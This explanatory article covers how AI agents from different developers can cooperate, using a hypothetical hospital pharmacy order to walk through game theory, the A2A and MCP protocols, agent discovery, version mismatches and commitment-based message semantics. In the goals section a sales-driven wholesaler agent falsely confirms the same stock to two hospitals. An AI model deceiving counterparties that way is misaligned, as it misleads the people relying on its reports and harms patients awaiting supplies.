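# Getting AI agents from different developers to cooperate with each other and with people

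## What dissimilar agents must share in order to cooperate

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions, often with a large language model at its core. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists customer service, content creation and healthcare among the fields that now use such agents. Many of their tasks involve more than one company. An agent that buys, books or schedules for one firm has to deal with whatever system the other firm runs, and the two will usually be heterogeneous agents, meaning that they differ in model, internal representation, training, developer or goals. Researchers have studied joint action among autonomous programs since the 1980s, first as distributed artificial intelligence and later as multi-agent systems. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues,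 2026) traces this history to the present. Language models revived the subject because an agent that can process ordinary language can at least attempt an exchange with a system its developer has never seen.

### Five differences that can spoil one order

In a hypothetical case, a hospital pharmacy needs 200 boxes of tablets by Friday. Its agent sends the order to a wholesaler's agent, which a different company built, and a pharmacist is responsible for whatever arrives. The two agents can differ in five respects, and a mismatch in any one is enough to ruin the order.

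The most obvious thing agents must share is a data format. For example, a pharmacy's software writes 9 October as 09/10. A wholesaler's software, which puts the month first, reads this as 10 September and rejects the order because that date has passed.

When agents use the same word differently, the mistake is harder to notice because no software reports an error. If "box" means a pack of 28 tablets to the pharmacy's agent and a carton of ten such packs to the warehouse's, an order for 200 boxes will bring the hospital 56,000 tablets instead of 5,600.

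A model holds information in internal representations, which are long lists of numbers whose meaning depends on that model's training. Suppose the pharmacy's agent has processed a note that several patients react badly to one manufacturer's coating. The wholesaler's model cannot use the numbers in the pharmacy's model, so the wholesaler's agent learns about the reactions only if the pharmacy's agent puts them into words. If the pharmacy's agent writes down only the drug and the strength, the wholesaler can fill the order exactly as written and still send the brand that those patients cannot take.

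Agents must also share habits of action. The pharmacy's agent treats the wholesaler's quotation as an acceptance and waits for delivery, while the wholesaler's agent holds the stock for an hour and waits for a final confirmation. Nothing ships because the hour passes without one.

The last difference is in goals. The wholesaler has told its agent to sell as much as possible this quarter. The agent has 200 packs in stock, has already promised them to another hospital, and confirms Friday to both hospitals. The message is valid and both sides understand every word the same way, but it is false. A better specification would have fixed the problems with the date and the pack size, but no specification changes what the wholesaler wants from the sale.

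### Matching and defecting

Coordination means choosing actions that fit together when the parties want the same outcome. Cooperation is broader and means acting for joint benefit, including when each party could gain by not doing so. Two small game-theory tables show why the difference matters.

In the mix-up over confirmations, each agent can follow a routine in which the buyer confirms last or one in which the seller does. Each cell gives the pharmacy's payoff, then the wholesaler's.

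| | Wholesaler: buyer confirms last | Wholesaler: seller confirms last |
|---|---|---|
| **Pharmacy: buyer confirms last** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Pharmacy: seller confirms last** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the pharmacy's agent expects the buyer-last routine, it gets 1 by following it and 0 by departing from it, and the same holds for the wholesaler's agent. Both matching cells are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither agent gains by changing only its own action. But the payoffs give no reason to prefer one equilibrium over the other. Agents that pick at random will match half the time and average 0.5 each.

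A convention would help them. It is one of several equally good ways of acting, and it works only if everyone follows the same one. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account in 1969, which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) summarises as the view that conventions are arbitrary patterns of behaviour that solve coordination problems within a group. The usual example is driving on the right in the United States. People can arrive at a convention without discussing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common stroke. Software developers more often write the convention down as a protocol, a set of published rules on which messages a system may send, in what form and in what order.

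Agents can also pick up conventions in training without anyone intending it. In self-play, a developer trains or tests an agent with copies of that agent as partners. The copies settle on one routine, and in the game above they score 1 whichever routine it is. Cross-play pairs agents that were trained separately. If two developers' agents each settled on a routine by chance, their average score in cross-play is back to 0.5, and neither developer's own results would have revealed the problem. *Convention for One Thought* argues that a single person can hold conventions with past and future selves. Self-play produces something similar, a regularity that helps an agent coordinate with its copies but not with unfamiliar agents. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) cites an example outside toy games, in which self-driving cars did well among other autonomous vehicles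 but struggled with human drivers, who assert themselves through small moves such as inching forward at a junction. Ad hoc teamwork, the study of agents that must work with unfamiliar teammates without agreeing on a method beforehand, starts from this difficulty.

Now suppose the payoffs are those that Dafoe and colleagues use for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents have agreed on everything, but either might break the agreement. The wholesaler can break it by promising the same stock twice, and the pharmacy can break it by cancelling late when a cheaper offer appears.

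| | Wholesaler keeps | Wholesaler breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Pharmacy keeps** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Pharmacy breaks** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent whose partner keeps the agreement gets 1.5 by breaking it, instead of 1. If the partner breaks it, the agent gets 0 by breaking it too, instead of −0.5. Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0 when they could each have had 1. A convention does not help here. In the matching game, an agent that confidently expects the other to follow the rule has a reason to follow it too, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma that agent would gain half a point by breaking it.

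Talk does help in some games that fall between these two. In the Stag Hunt, again with the payoffs of Dafoe and colleagues, each agent gets 1 if both make the effort, an agent that holds back gets 0 whatever the other does, and an agent that makes the effort alone loses 1.2. An agent should join in only if it thinks the chance that its partner will join is above 6/11, or about 55 per cent, so doubt alone can make both hold back. An honest announcement solves this problem, because an agent that says it will join, and is believed, does best by joining. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can freely promise to keep the agreement, but it does best by breaking that promise.

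Something has to change the payoffs or tie this order to other orders. A contract that fines the defector more than 0.5 makes keeping the agreement the better choice against either kind of partner, provided that somebody outside the game can detect the breach and collect the fine. Repeated trade can have the same effect. Let *p* be the chance that another order follows each one, and suppose that a single breach ends all trust for good. Keeping the agreement is then worth 1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1/(1 − *p*), compared with 1.5 for one breach and nothing afterwards, so it is the better choice when *p* is above one third. A wholesaler that supplies the hospital every week is well above that threshold, but *p* is zero for an agent that will never meet the buyer again.

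### The arithmetic of a common protocol

Where the problem really is one of matching, the case for standards is strong because they reduce the number of adapters needed. If every pair among *N* systems needs its own adapter, there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 adapters, or 45 for ten systems. With one protocol, the ten developers write ten implementations, and an eleventh adds one more instead of ten adapters. *Why Interoperability is Hard* (Benson, 2012) applies the formula to hospital computing, where six systems need 15 interfaces and a hundred need 4,950. The growth is quadratic, although Benson calls it exponential. Doubling the number of systems from ten to twenty roughly quadruples the count, from 45 to 190. The same reasoning lies behind Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that lets agents find each other and delegate tasks, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets agents use tools and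 data sources.

A common format saves less in small groups than the number of adapters suggests. Each adapter contains two translators, one for each direction, and each system that uses a common format also needs two, one into the format and one out of it. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a catalogue of designs for connecting business software, points out that two applications need only two translators if they convert directly but four if they use a common format. With three systems, both approaches need six translators. With ten, direct conversion needs 90 and a common format needs 20. An article in ACM Queue explains that a common format can also lose information, because each message is translated twice and each translation can drop some of it. If the pharmacy and the wholesaler both record the expiry date of a batch but the common format has no field for it, the date is lost.

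### What a connection leaves open

Agents that are connected must still agree on how to work together, as experience with earlier agents shows. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body founded in 1996, standardised message types, directories and interaction rules in great detail. Yet Petrova and colleagues report that in trials such as Agentcities, agents that complied with these standards still needed agreements beyond them to work together. Benson found much the same in medicine, where choosing a common language was only the first step and developers then had to define each transaction unambiguously. The guidelines for one successful project in England, which sent laboratory results to family doctors, ran to almost a million words, and he warns that a specification that long creates errors of its own.

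Yuan and colleagues compared 18 current protocols and found good support for delivering and structuring messages, but little for clarifying a request, aligning context or verifying that the result is what the sender meant. In their example, the protocols can deliver and correctly parse an instruction to book a flight to Springfield, but have no built-in step for asking which Springfield. A language-model agent can still ask in plain text, but whether it does depends on its developer's prompts and wrapper code, which the other company doesn't control. A standard's name can also suggest more agreement on meaning than the standard provides. *Agent-OSI* (2026) proposes an architecture for networks of agents with a top layer called semantic interoperability, but the paper notes that this layer standardises machine-checkable schemas and leaves deeper agreement on meaning as an open research problem.

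Being able to connect also doesn't make an agent good at its job. A wholesaler's agent may implement the protocol correctly and still plan deliveries badly, such as by accepting an order for Friday delivery on a route that the van drives on Mondays.

Interoperability is the ability of separately built systems to exchange information and use it correctly. Engineers usually divide it into levels. ISO/IEC's *Internet of things (IoT)* (2019), an international standard for connected devices, divides interoperability into five "facets" that apply fairly well to agents.

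| Level | What has to hold for the order | Facet in ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | The order reaches the wholesaler's server | Transport |
| Format | The software there can pick out product, quantity and date | Syntactic |
| Meaning | Both sides take "box" to be the same pack | Semantic |
| Behaviour | The right 200 packs arrive by Friday | Behavioural |
| Authority | The agent had the right to place this order, and a known person answers for it | Policy |

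The match is loosest in the last row. ISO/IEC uses "policy interoperability" to mean that systems work together while complying with the legal and organisational rules that apply to them, which is broader than one agent's right to spend a hospital's money. Other schemes divide interoperability into different levels. Yuan and colleagues make meaning the last level. Benson adds a process level, at which people share an understanding and coordinate their work, and the European Commission's *Integrated public service governance* includes legal and organisational layers alongside the semantic and technical ones.

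Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. For example, the right tablets can arrive on time even though the order exceeded the agent's spending limit, leaving the pharmacist with a problem that the delivery record won't show. The table has no separate row for goals. ISO/IEC defines behavioural interoperability as the actual result achieving the expected outcome, which works well only if the buyer and seller expect the same outcome.

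### Cooperation among machines and with people

Before language-model agents were in wide use, Dafoe and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind and Oxford, addressed the question of goals directly in a paper proposing "Cooperative AI" as a field of research. The field would study situations in which agents, whether machines, people or organisations, could improve their joint welfare but would find it hard to do so.

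They sorted such situations by how far interests coincide, from pure common interest through mixed motives to pure conflict, and argued that pure conflict is rare. Two players with two options each can face 144 distinct games, counting only how the players rank the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority of these games contain some common interest. Machine learning had nonetheless concentrated on contests such as chess, Go and poker. By a rough keyword count, 10 to 15 per cent of citations to multi-agent work in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers went to studies of pure conflict, against 2 per cent in economics papers.

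The paper then lists four things that help agents cooperate. Understanding means knowing another party's beliefs, incentives and abilities, and communication means exchanging information and intentions. Commitments counter the temptation to break a deal, as the fine does in the pharmacy's case. Institutions are the surrounding rules, from informal norms to courts. The mix that agents need depends on who their partners are. Two machines may exchange far more data than people could and may develop signals that no person can interpret. A machine that works with people has to allow for their mental shortcuts and expectations and act in ways they can follow.

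Dafoe and colleagues also separated "vertical" coordination, between a person and the machine that acts for that person, from "horizontal" coordination, between parties whose separate interests all count. They focused on the horizontal kind and left the vertical kind largely to research on AI alignment. The pharmacist faces both at once. She needs an ordering agent that shares her goals, and that agent has to deal with a wholesaler whose goals are different. Even perfect loyalty to her would not get the two agents out of the cell where both sides earn 0.

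## Finding another developer's agent and exchanging tasks with it

Before the two agents can settle anything, the pharmacy's agent has to find the wholesaler's agent and hand over the order, which it can do through the A2A protocol. According to *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide by Ghumare (2026), Google released the protocol in April 2025, and version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026. That version changed so much that Ghumare considers almost every 2025 guide wrong about individual fields.

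A2A has four main objects. An Agent Card is a file that lists an agent's skills, addresses and login requirements. A message is one communication from either side, and its parts can hold text, files, links or structured data. A task is a piece of work with its own identifier and a record of its progress. An artifact is something the task produces, such as a document or a set of figures. The agent that hands over work is the client and the agent that does it is the server, so the pharmacy's agent is the client in this order.

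### The order, step by step

The pharmacy already knows the wholesaler's domain name. Its agent fetches the card from a fixed path on that domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. The wholesaler's card might look like this, although a real one would give full HTTPS addresses:

```json
{
  "name": "Wholesaler Ordering Agent",
  "description": "Supplies medicines to hospital pharmacies.",
  "version": "2.3.0",
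  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {"url": "wholesaler.example/a2a/grpc",
     "protocolBinding": "GRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0"},
    {"url": "wholesaler.example/a2a/json",
     "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON", "protocolVersion": "1.0"}
  ],
  "capabilities": {"streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true},
  "defaultInputModes": ["application/json", "text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
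  "skills": [
    {"id": "supply-medicine",
     "name": "Supply medicine",
     "description": "Takes an order and arranges delivery.",
     "tags": ["pharmacy", "wholesale"]}
  ]
}
```

The client then chooses an interface. Each entry under `supportedInterfaces` combines an address, a protocol version and a binding, which is the technical form messages take. The wholesaler lists its preferred interface first, and the client must use the first one it supports. The pharmacy's agent has no gRPC software, so it skips to the HTTP entry. It still gets the same operations and equivalent results, because the A2A specification requires this of all an agent's bindings.

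Now the client can send the order (the login line is left out here):

```
POST /a2a/json/message:send
A2A-Version: 1.0
Content-Type: application/a2a+json

{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "order-4471",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      {"text": "Please deliver this order by Friday."},
      {"data": {"product": "example tablets 50 mg",
                "packs": 200, "tabletsPerPack": 28,
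                "deliverBy": "2026-10-09"}}
    ]
  },
  "configuration": {"returnImmediately": true}
}
```

The client has to send the `A2A-Version` header with every request, because a server that receives no version must assume 0.3. `ROLE_USER` marks a message as going from client to server, whether or not a person wrote it. With `returnImmediately`, the client asks for a reply as soon as the task exists instead of waiting for the task to finish. The pharmacy chose the names inside `data`, such as `tabletsPerPack`. A2A has no vocabulary for medicine orders, so the wholesaler's agent can misinterpret these names even when the message is valid.

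A server may answer a simple question with a message, without creating a task. An order takes longer, so the wholesaler's agent creates a task and returns its identifier, which only the server can issue. Suppose the agent finds that it has only 150 packs of the usual brand. It pauses the task and asks whether it may make up the rest with another manufacturer's tablets. The pharmacy's agent, which has the note about patients who react to one manufacturer's coating, replies with the name of the brand to avoid. The reply includes the task identifier, so the wholesaler's agent can match it to the right order.

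When the task ends, the client collects the artifact, here a confirmation with the brands, batch numbers and delivery date. A2A forbids developers from relying on messages for such critical details, because a server need not keep every message in a task's history and a client that loses its connection may miss some. If the wholesaler's agent mentions a late change of brand only in a progress message, the pharmacist may never see it.

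### The states of a task

A task can be in one of eight states, and a ninth value means the state is unknown. The table omits the `TASK_STATE_` prefix that each name has in the protocol.

| Group | States | What the client can do |
|---|---|---|
| Active | `SUBMITTED`, `WORKING` | Wait, check progress or request cancellation |
| Interrupted | `INPUT_REQUIRED`, `AUTH_REQUIRED` | Supply the missing information, or obtain a login or an approval |
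| Terminal | `COMPLETED`, `FAILED`, `CANCELED`, `REJECTED` | Collect any artifacts and start a new task for further work |

`REJECTED` means the server decided not to do the work, while `FAILED` means the work ended in an error. The pharmacy's agent could reasonably retry after a failure, but after a rejection it should probably try another wholesaler. It can also ask to cancel a task, but cancellation isn't guaranteed. For example, the van may have left by the time the request arrives.

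A server puts a task into the `AUTH_REQUIRED` state when it needs a credential or a person's approval to continue. If the client is itself doing a task for another agent, it can put that task into the same state, passing the request up until it reaches somebody who can decide. Ghumare (2026) stresses in the second part of *A2A v1.0* that the state does not grant permission by itself.

The specification defines `COMPLETED` only as a task that has finished successfully, and the server sets that state. A wholesaler's agent might set it when the van arrives at the hospital, or two days earlier when the agent books the order. A pharmacy that treats the state as proof of delivery could therefore run out of tablets while its records show a completed order. The two companies have to agree separately on what counts as finished.

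### Following a task that takes days

A client can learn about a task's progress in three ways. The first is polling, in which the client asks for the task's current state at intervals. This works even if the client is behind a firewall that blocks all incoming traffic, but the client learns of changes late and makes many useless requests. An agent that checks on a two-day delivery every ten minutes makes 288 requests and might learn of only four changes.

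With streaming, the client holds a connection open and the server sends each change as it happens. This suits short jobs and people watching a screen. A task can have several streams, so the pharmacist's display and the ordering agent can both receive the updates in the same order. If a client loses the connection, it can subscribe again, and the server must first send the task's current state.

With push notifications, the client registers a web address, and the server sends an HTTP request to it whenever the task changes. The client doesn't have to keep a connection open, so push suits long jobs between two companies' servers. But the server only has to try to send each notification once, and it may stop trying after repeated failures. It may also deliver the same notification twice, so the pharmacy's software must not add the same 200 packs to its stock record both times.

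Streaming and push notifications are optional, and an agent's card shows whether it offers them. For a two-day order, the pharmacy's best option is to use push notifications and also poll a few times a day in case one is lost.

### What the client cannot see

A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the client sees the card, the messages, the task's states and the artifacts, but not the server's model, memory, tools or plan. Companies can therefore trade through their agents without opening their systems to each other, and either can rebuild its agent without asking the other to change anything.

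This limits what the pharmacy can find out. When the task is in the `WORKING` state, the pharmacy's agent cannot tell whether staff are packing the boxes or the wholesaler is still waiting for a manufacturer. It also cannot check whether the wholesaler has promised the same stock to another hospital or passed the order to a third company. The card gives a version number for the wholesaler's agent but has no standard field for its model, so the wholesaler could replace the model without any visible sign. Developers can add fields through extensions, which a card lists and may mark as compulsory for clients, but the pharmacy still learns only what the wholesaler chooses to disclose.

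### When to offer a tool and when to offer an agent

An MCP tool is a function on a server that an AI application can call. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) illustrates how MCP differs from A2A with an order much like the pharmacy's. A restaurant manager's agent reads the restaurant's stock records through MCP, then uses A2A to ask suppliers' agents for prices and delivery times. A supplier's agent may propose a substitute if an ingredient has run out. Two other protocols handle checkout and proof that somebody authorised the payment.

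This division was clearer before MCP's 2026-07-28 revision. In the previous version, a client began with a handshake, and the server could issue a session identifier that every later request had to carry. If it did, the operator had to route all of a client's requests to the same machine or give all its machines a shared store of sessions. The revision removes the handshake and the session, according to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's details, so any machine can answer it.

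Servers can still keep track of work that spans several calls. For instance, a server that fills a shopping basket returns a `basket_id`, and the client's model supplies that identifier in later calls. According to the announcement, this is often better than a hidden session because the model can reason about the identifier and pass it between tools. However, if the model supplies the wrong identifier, items go into the wrong basket.

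Two other parts of the revision bring MCP closer to A2A. A server that needs an answer in the middle of a call can return its questions, and the client repeats the call with the answers included. An optional extension called Tasks lets a server reply with a handle for a long job, which the client can use to check, update or cancel the job. But the MCP maintainers removed the command for listing tasks, because without sessions a server could not safely limit the list to one client's tasks. A2A added such a command in version 1.0 and requires the server to show only the tasks that the logged-in client may see.

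Either protocol can now support a long job with questions along the way, so the choice between them should depend more on who decides what happens next. Jones and Blount also draw the line by the kind of interaction rather than the code behind the address. If the pharmacy's agent only needs the price of a pack or the number in stock, the wholesaler should offer a tool with a fixed input and output. If the wholesaler has to work out how to fill an order, ask questions and suggest alternatives, it should offer an agent. Many companies will need to offer both tools and agents.

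### The same agents built on both protocols

Developers can also expose an agent as a single MCP tool, and some who already use MCP prefer this to adopting another protocol. In *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*, Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by building the same group of agents with each protocol. They knew of no earlier empirical comparison.

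The agents had to turn a written description, such as one of a library with its books and authors, into a formal software model. A coordinating agent sent the description to a solution agent, which used a language model to write a draft. A checking agent then parsed the draft for syntax errors, and another agent used a language model to compare it with the description. If either found a fault, the coordinator sent the feedback to the solution agent and asked for another draft, up to a set number of attempts. Both versions followed this fixed procedure, used the same language model, and mixed Java and Python. The team ran them on 30 descriptions, 20 of them complex, and judged the protocols against seven requirements drawn from earlier surveys and industrial partners.

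| Measure | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,255 | 1,898 |
| Kinds of coordination mechanism used | 4 | 10 |
| Stages in one delegation | 2 | 6 |
| Requirements met | 5 | 6 |
| Requirements partly met | 1 | 1 |
| Requirements not met | 1 | 0 |

The A2A version took about 51 per cent more code than the MCP version. An agent in the MCP version delegated work by opening a connection and calling a tool. In the A2A version it also had to discover the other agent, create a task, follow the task's states, and handle the artifact and the end of the task. The protocols differed on only one requirement, support for conversations of several turns. A2A has a state for requesting input, while programmers using MCP had to keep track of the conversation themselves. Neither protocol could fully trace a job through the group of agents without outside software.

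MCP's advantage in code is partly due to the task. None of the agents asked for clarification, and the team assessed support for it by reading the specifications, so many of A2A's features were barely used. An order that involved agreeing on a substitution and tracking a delivery would use more of them, and a developer working with MCP would have to write some of the missing features. Both protocols have also changed since. The assessment of MCP doesn't cover the input requests and the Tasks extension in the July revision, and the A2A code sets a "final" flag that version 1.0 no longer has.

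Predoaia and colleagues present the work as an experience report and do not claim that one protocol is better in general. Because one team wrote all the agents, the study is better evidence of how much effort it takes to build with each protocol than of whether agents from different developers would work together.

### Finding an agent at an unknown address

A client can use the fixed path only if it already knows the domain. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), an Internet-Draft, distinguishes discovery before a task, through a settings file or a fixed address, from discovery during the task, when the agent queries some source to meet a new need. The pharmacy's usual wholesaler belongs in a settings file, but if that wholesaler rejects the order on Thursday afternoon, the pharmacy's agent needs a way to look for another.

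One way to find an agent is through a registry, a catalogue that somebody maintains. A2A's *agent discovery* guide mentions catalogues for a single company or team as well as public marketplaces. A hospital that may buy only from licensed suppliers would probably prefer a registry of approved wholesalers to an open search. But Ghumare points out that A2A has no standard registry and no standard way to query one. A client that uses several registries may therefore need an adapter for each, which brings back some of the work that a common protocol was supposed to remove.

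In *ARD Specification*, Bu, Guha and Smith (2026) propose a newer approach called Agentic Resource Discovery, a common way to describe and search for agents, tools and other services. They argue that installing each agent by hand will not work when there are thousands or millions of them, and that a client cannot fit every description into its model's context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once. Under their proposal, a search service makes the choice instead, and it can also use information about who published an agent, how people use it, what kinds of request it suits and which rules it complies with. The current version, 0.91 of August 2026, is still a proposal.

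A company takes part by describing its services on its own domain. specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* summarises an earlier form, in which the company publishes a catalogue at `/.well-known/ai-catalog.json` that can list both A2A agents and MCP servers. Version 0.91 keeps existing entries valid. The pharmacy's agent would query the search service, choose a wholesaler from the results and then fetch its Agent Card as before. Using the search service saves space in the model's context, but it lets the service's operator influence which wholesalers the hospital considers.

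Agent Network Protocol (ANP), a separate open-source project, starts by giving each agent a decentralised identifier, a type of name standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium that leads to a document with the holder's public keys. Another agent can use those keys to check that a message came from the holder of the name, even if the two companies share no login provider. ANP's own type of identifier keeps the document on an ordinary web domain, so it still relies on domain names. The pharmacy can use an identifier to confirm that it has reached the same agent as last week, but not to choose a wholesaler.

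### Common failures

A mismatch between protocol versions is the easiest to diagnose, because it produces a `VersionNotSupportedError`. In Ghumare's example, a client on version 0.3 calls an agent that offers only 1.0. The agent's developer can fix this by adding an interface for the older version to the agent's card. Even careful developers are likely to run into such mismatches, because the A2A project's software kits add support for new versions at different times. The JavaScript kit reached general availability for version 1.0 on 22 July 2026, more than four months after the specification froze.

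Other mismatches produce no clear error. Version 1.0 renamed the state `completed` to `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED`, so hand-written code that still checks for the old name may keep waiting for an order that has already finished. The specification requires servers to treat a request without a version header as version 0.3. Clix does this, but Corti treats it as 1.0. A client whose developer forgot the header would therefore work with Corti but might fail with the next partner, who would appear to be at fault. Vectara's *A2A Protocol* documentation puts the version 1.0 card at a nonstandard path, `/.well-known/a2a/v1/agent-card.json`, so a client that tries only the standard path will miss it.

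**Calls that time out.** Unless the client sets `returnImmediately`, the server holds the connection open until the task ends or needs input. Ghumare thinks this default is the most likely reason that agent calls time out at a gateway, the machine that passes traffic between networks. The specification is inconsistent, requiring an immediate reply in its description of the send operation but making waiting the default in its description of the settings. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for developers, also lists waiting as the default.

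After a time-out, the pharmacy's agent cannot tell whether the order exists. If it sends the order again, it may buy 400 packs, because A2A lets servers recognise a repeated message by its identifier but does not require them to. The agent should first list its recent tasks and look for the order. If it has to resend the order, it should keep the same message identifier so that a server that checks for duplicates can recognise the repeat.

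**Messages to finished tasks.** A task in a terminal state can never restart. If the pharmacist wants another 50 packs on Monday and her agent sends the request under the old task identifier, the server returns an `UnsupportedOperationError`. According to A2A's *life of a task*, her agent should instead start a new interaction with the same context identifier, which groups related work, and refer to the earlier task. The wholesaler's agent can then work out which tablets she means.

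**Untested skills.** A skill on a card consists mainly of a name, a description, some tags and sometimes a few example requests, all written by the agent's developer. Ghumare describes the examples as "closer to product copy than to documentation". A signature can show that nobody has altered the card, but not that the description is true. The wholesaler's agent might advertise delivery by Friday although its developer tested it only on orders with no deadline. It would accept the pharmacy's order, pass through the normal states and report completion, and the pharmacy would learn of the problem only when the delivery didn't arrive.

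One check in specification.website's *A2A agent cards* is to connect a second client and complete at least one skill from start to finish. This catches more problems than validating the agent card does, but one success is little evidence that the agent can handle unusual orders. A pharmacy could start with a small order whose failure would do little harm, and include a deadline and a brand restriction to test the conditions it cares about.

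## Making a message mean the same thing to both agents

As in the earlier mix-up between packs and cartons, an order can pass every protocol check and still bring the wrong quantity. Suppose the pharmacy also buys a second medicine, which its own records count in boxes of 20 tablets. The wholesaler's catalogue counts the same medicine in boxes of 100. The pharmacy's agent sends this data:

```json
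{"product": "example tablets 5 mg", "quantity": 200,
 "unit": "box", "deliverBy": "2026-10-09"}
```

The pharmacy expects 4,000 tablets and the wholesaler packs 20,000. The JSON is well formed and even has a field for the unit, and the task ends in the `COMPLETED` state. The pharmacist discovers the mismatch only when five times the usual stock arrives. If the box sizes had been reversed, the hospital would have received a fifth of what it needed.

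### Message types defined by beliefs

Researchers first tried to give messages a fixed meaning by standardising the kinds of message that agents can send. They took the idea from speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language that treats speaking as a form of action. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of a football referee, who changes the state of the game by calling "foul", while a player who shouts the same word does not.

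KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, was an early language of this kind. Its designers pictured each agent as a store of facts, which it could pass on using message types such as `tell`. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) later developed its own agent communication language, FIPA ACL. The *Communicative Act Library Specification* (FIPA, 2002) defines 22 message types, including `inform`, `request` and `propose`. The type makes clear whether "200 boxes by Friday" is a report, an order or an offer. Separate types for proposing and for accepting a proposal would also have prevented the earlier mix-up, in which the pharmacy's agent mistook a quotation for an acceptance.

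An agent may leave out any of these types except `not-understood`, but if it uses one it must follow the official definition. For a sender *i*, a receiver *j* and a statement φ, the definition of `inform` is:

```
<i, inform(j, φ)>
  Feasibility precondition:  B_i φ  ∧  ¬B_i (Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)
  Rational effect:           B_j φ
```

B_i φ means that *i* believes φ. Bif_j φ means that *j* already believes either φ or its opposite, and Uif_j φ means that *j* leans one way without being certain. So a sender may inform a receiver of something only if the sender believes it and does not think the receiver already has a view on it. The rational effect is what the sender intends, that the receiver will believe it too. According to FIPA, whether this happens depends on the receiver's trust in the sender.

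The rule seems sensible if φ is "200 boxes are in stock", but it is awkward for careful trading. Once the wholesaler's agent thinks both sides know the terms, it is no longer allowed to use `inform` to repeat them, even though reading the terms back is a good way to expose a misunderstanding.

FIPA defined many of the other message types in terms of `inform`. An agent that sends `agree` is informing the other that it intends to act. An agent that sends `propose` is informing the other that it will intend to act once the other wants the action and certain conditions hold. Under these definitions, when the wholesaler's agent promises to deliver, it is reporting its own internal state.

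The types also don't specify what the content means. FIPA illustrates `propose` with an offer to sell 50 boxes of plums for $5, which it encodes as `(sell plum 50)`, with no mention of boxes. The message names an ontology, `fruit-market`, but the 50 means boxes only if that ontology or the agents' developers define it that way.

### From beliefs to public commitments

Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, objected in 1998 that outsiders cannot check an agent's beliefs. Suppose the wholesaler's agent reports stock that doesn't exist. By FIPA's definition, it has misused `inform` only if it didn't believe its own report, and the pharmacy cannot tell whether it did. The wholesaler's developer may not know either. The agent might be a simple database query or a language model with no separate list of beliefs, and it is unclear what "believes" would mean for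 either. A standard is of little use between companies that don't trust each other if nobody can tell who has broken it.

Singh proposed defining messages by their public effects instead. *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2013) presents the views of nine researchers, including Singh. They disagreed on much, but agreed that FIPA's definitions do not suit open systems and that the idea of a commitment is important for defining what messages mean.

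*Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) uses the usual notation, C(debtor, creditor, condition, result), but with the terms "antecedent" and "consequent" for the last two. The debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the result if the condition holds. Here are the commitments for the pharmacy's order, with an invented price of £900.

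| Event | Commitments in force afterwards |
|---|---|
| The wholesaler offers 4,000 tablets by Friday for £900 | C(wholesaler, pharmacy, pharmacy accepts, 4,000 tablets arrive by Friday) |
| The pharmacy accepts | C(wholesaler, pharmacy, true, 4,000 tablets arrive by Friday) and C(pharmacy, wholesaler, 4,000 tablets arrive by Friday, £900 paid) |
| The tablets arrive on Thursday | C(pharmacy, wholesaler, true, £900 paid) |
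| The pharmacy pays | None |

The word "true" means that nothing further has to happen before the debtor owes the result. If Friday passes without a delivery, anyone who has the messages and the delivery record can see that the wholesaler has broken its commitment, regardless of what its agent believed. Enforcing the commitment is a separate problem for contracts and institutions.

A commitment makes clear who owes what to whom only if both sides interpret its terms the same way. The last slot in the wholesaler's commitment is "4,000 tablets". If it were "200 boxes", the wholesaler could deliver 20,000 tablets and claim to have kept its word, while the pharmacy could claim that it had not.

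### Replies and remaining difficulties

Some researchers defended belief-based definitions for a narrower setting. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) accepts that nobody has a principled way to attribute beliefs to arbitrary software. But a programming language for agents, such as AgentSpeak, can specify exactly when a program believes something, so the program's messages can have checkable definitions. This works if every agent uses that language, but it doesn't help a pharmacy whose supplier keeps its agent's workings private.

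Two agents can disagree about whether a commitment exists when their messages cross in transit. Suppose the wholesaler's agent withdraws an offer just as the pharmacy's agent accepts it. Each sends its message before seeing the other's, so the pharmacy's agent infers that the wholesaler must deliver, while the wholesaler's agent infers that it owes nothing. Amit Chopra and colleagues describe this problem and report a set of rules for commitments that avoids it. The agents also need to know which messages belong together. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019) points out that the state of a commitment depends on several related messages, such as one that creates it and one that discharges it. For example, a pharmacy with two open orders for the same tablets has to know which order a delivery fulfils.

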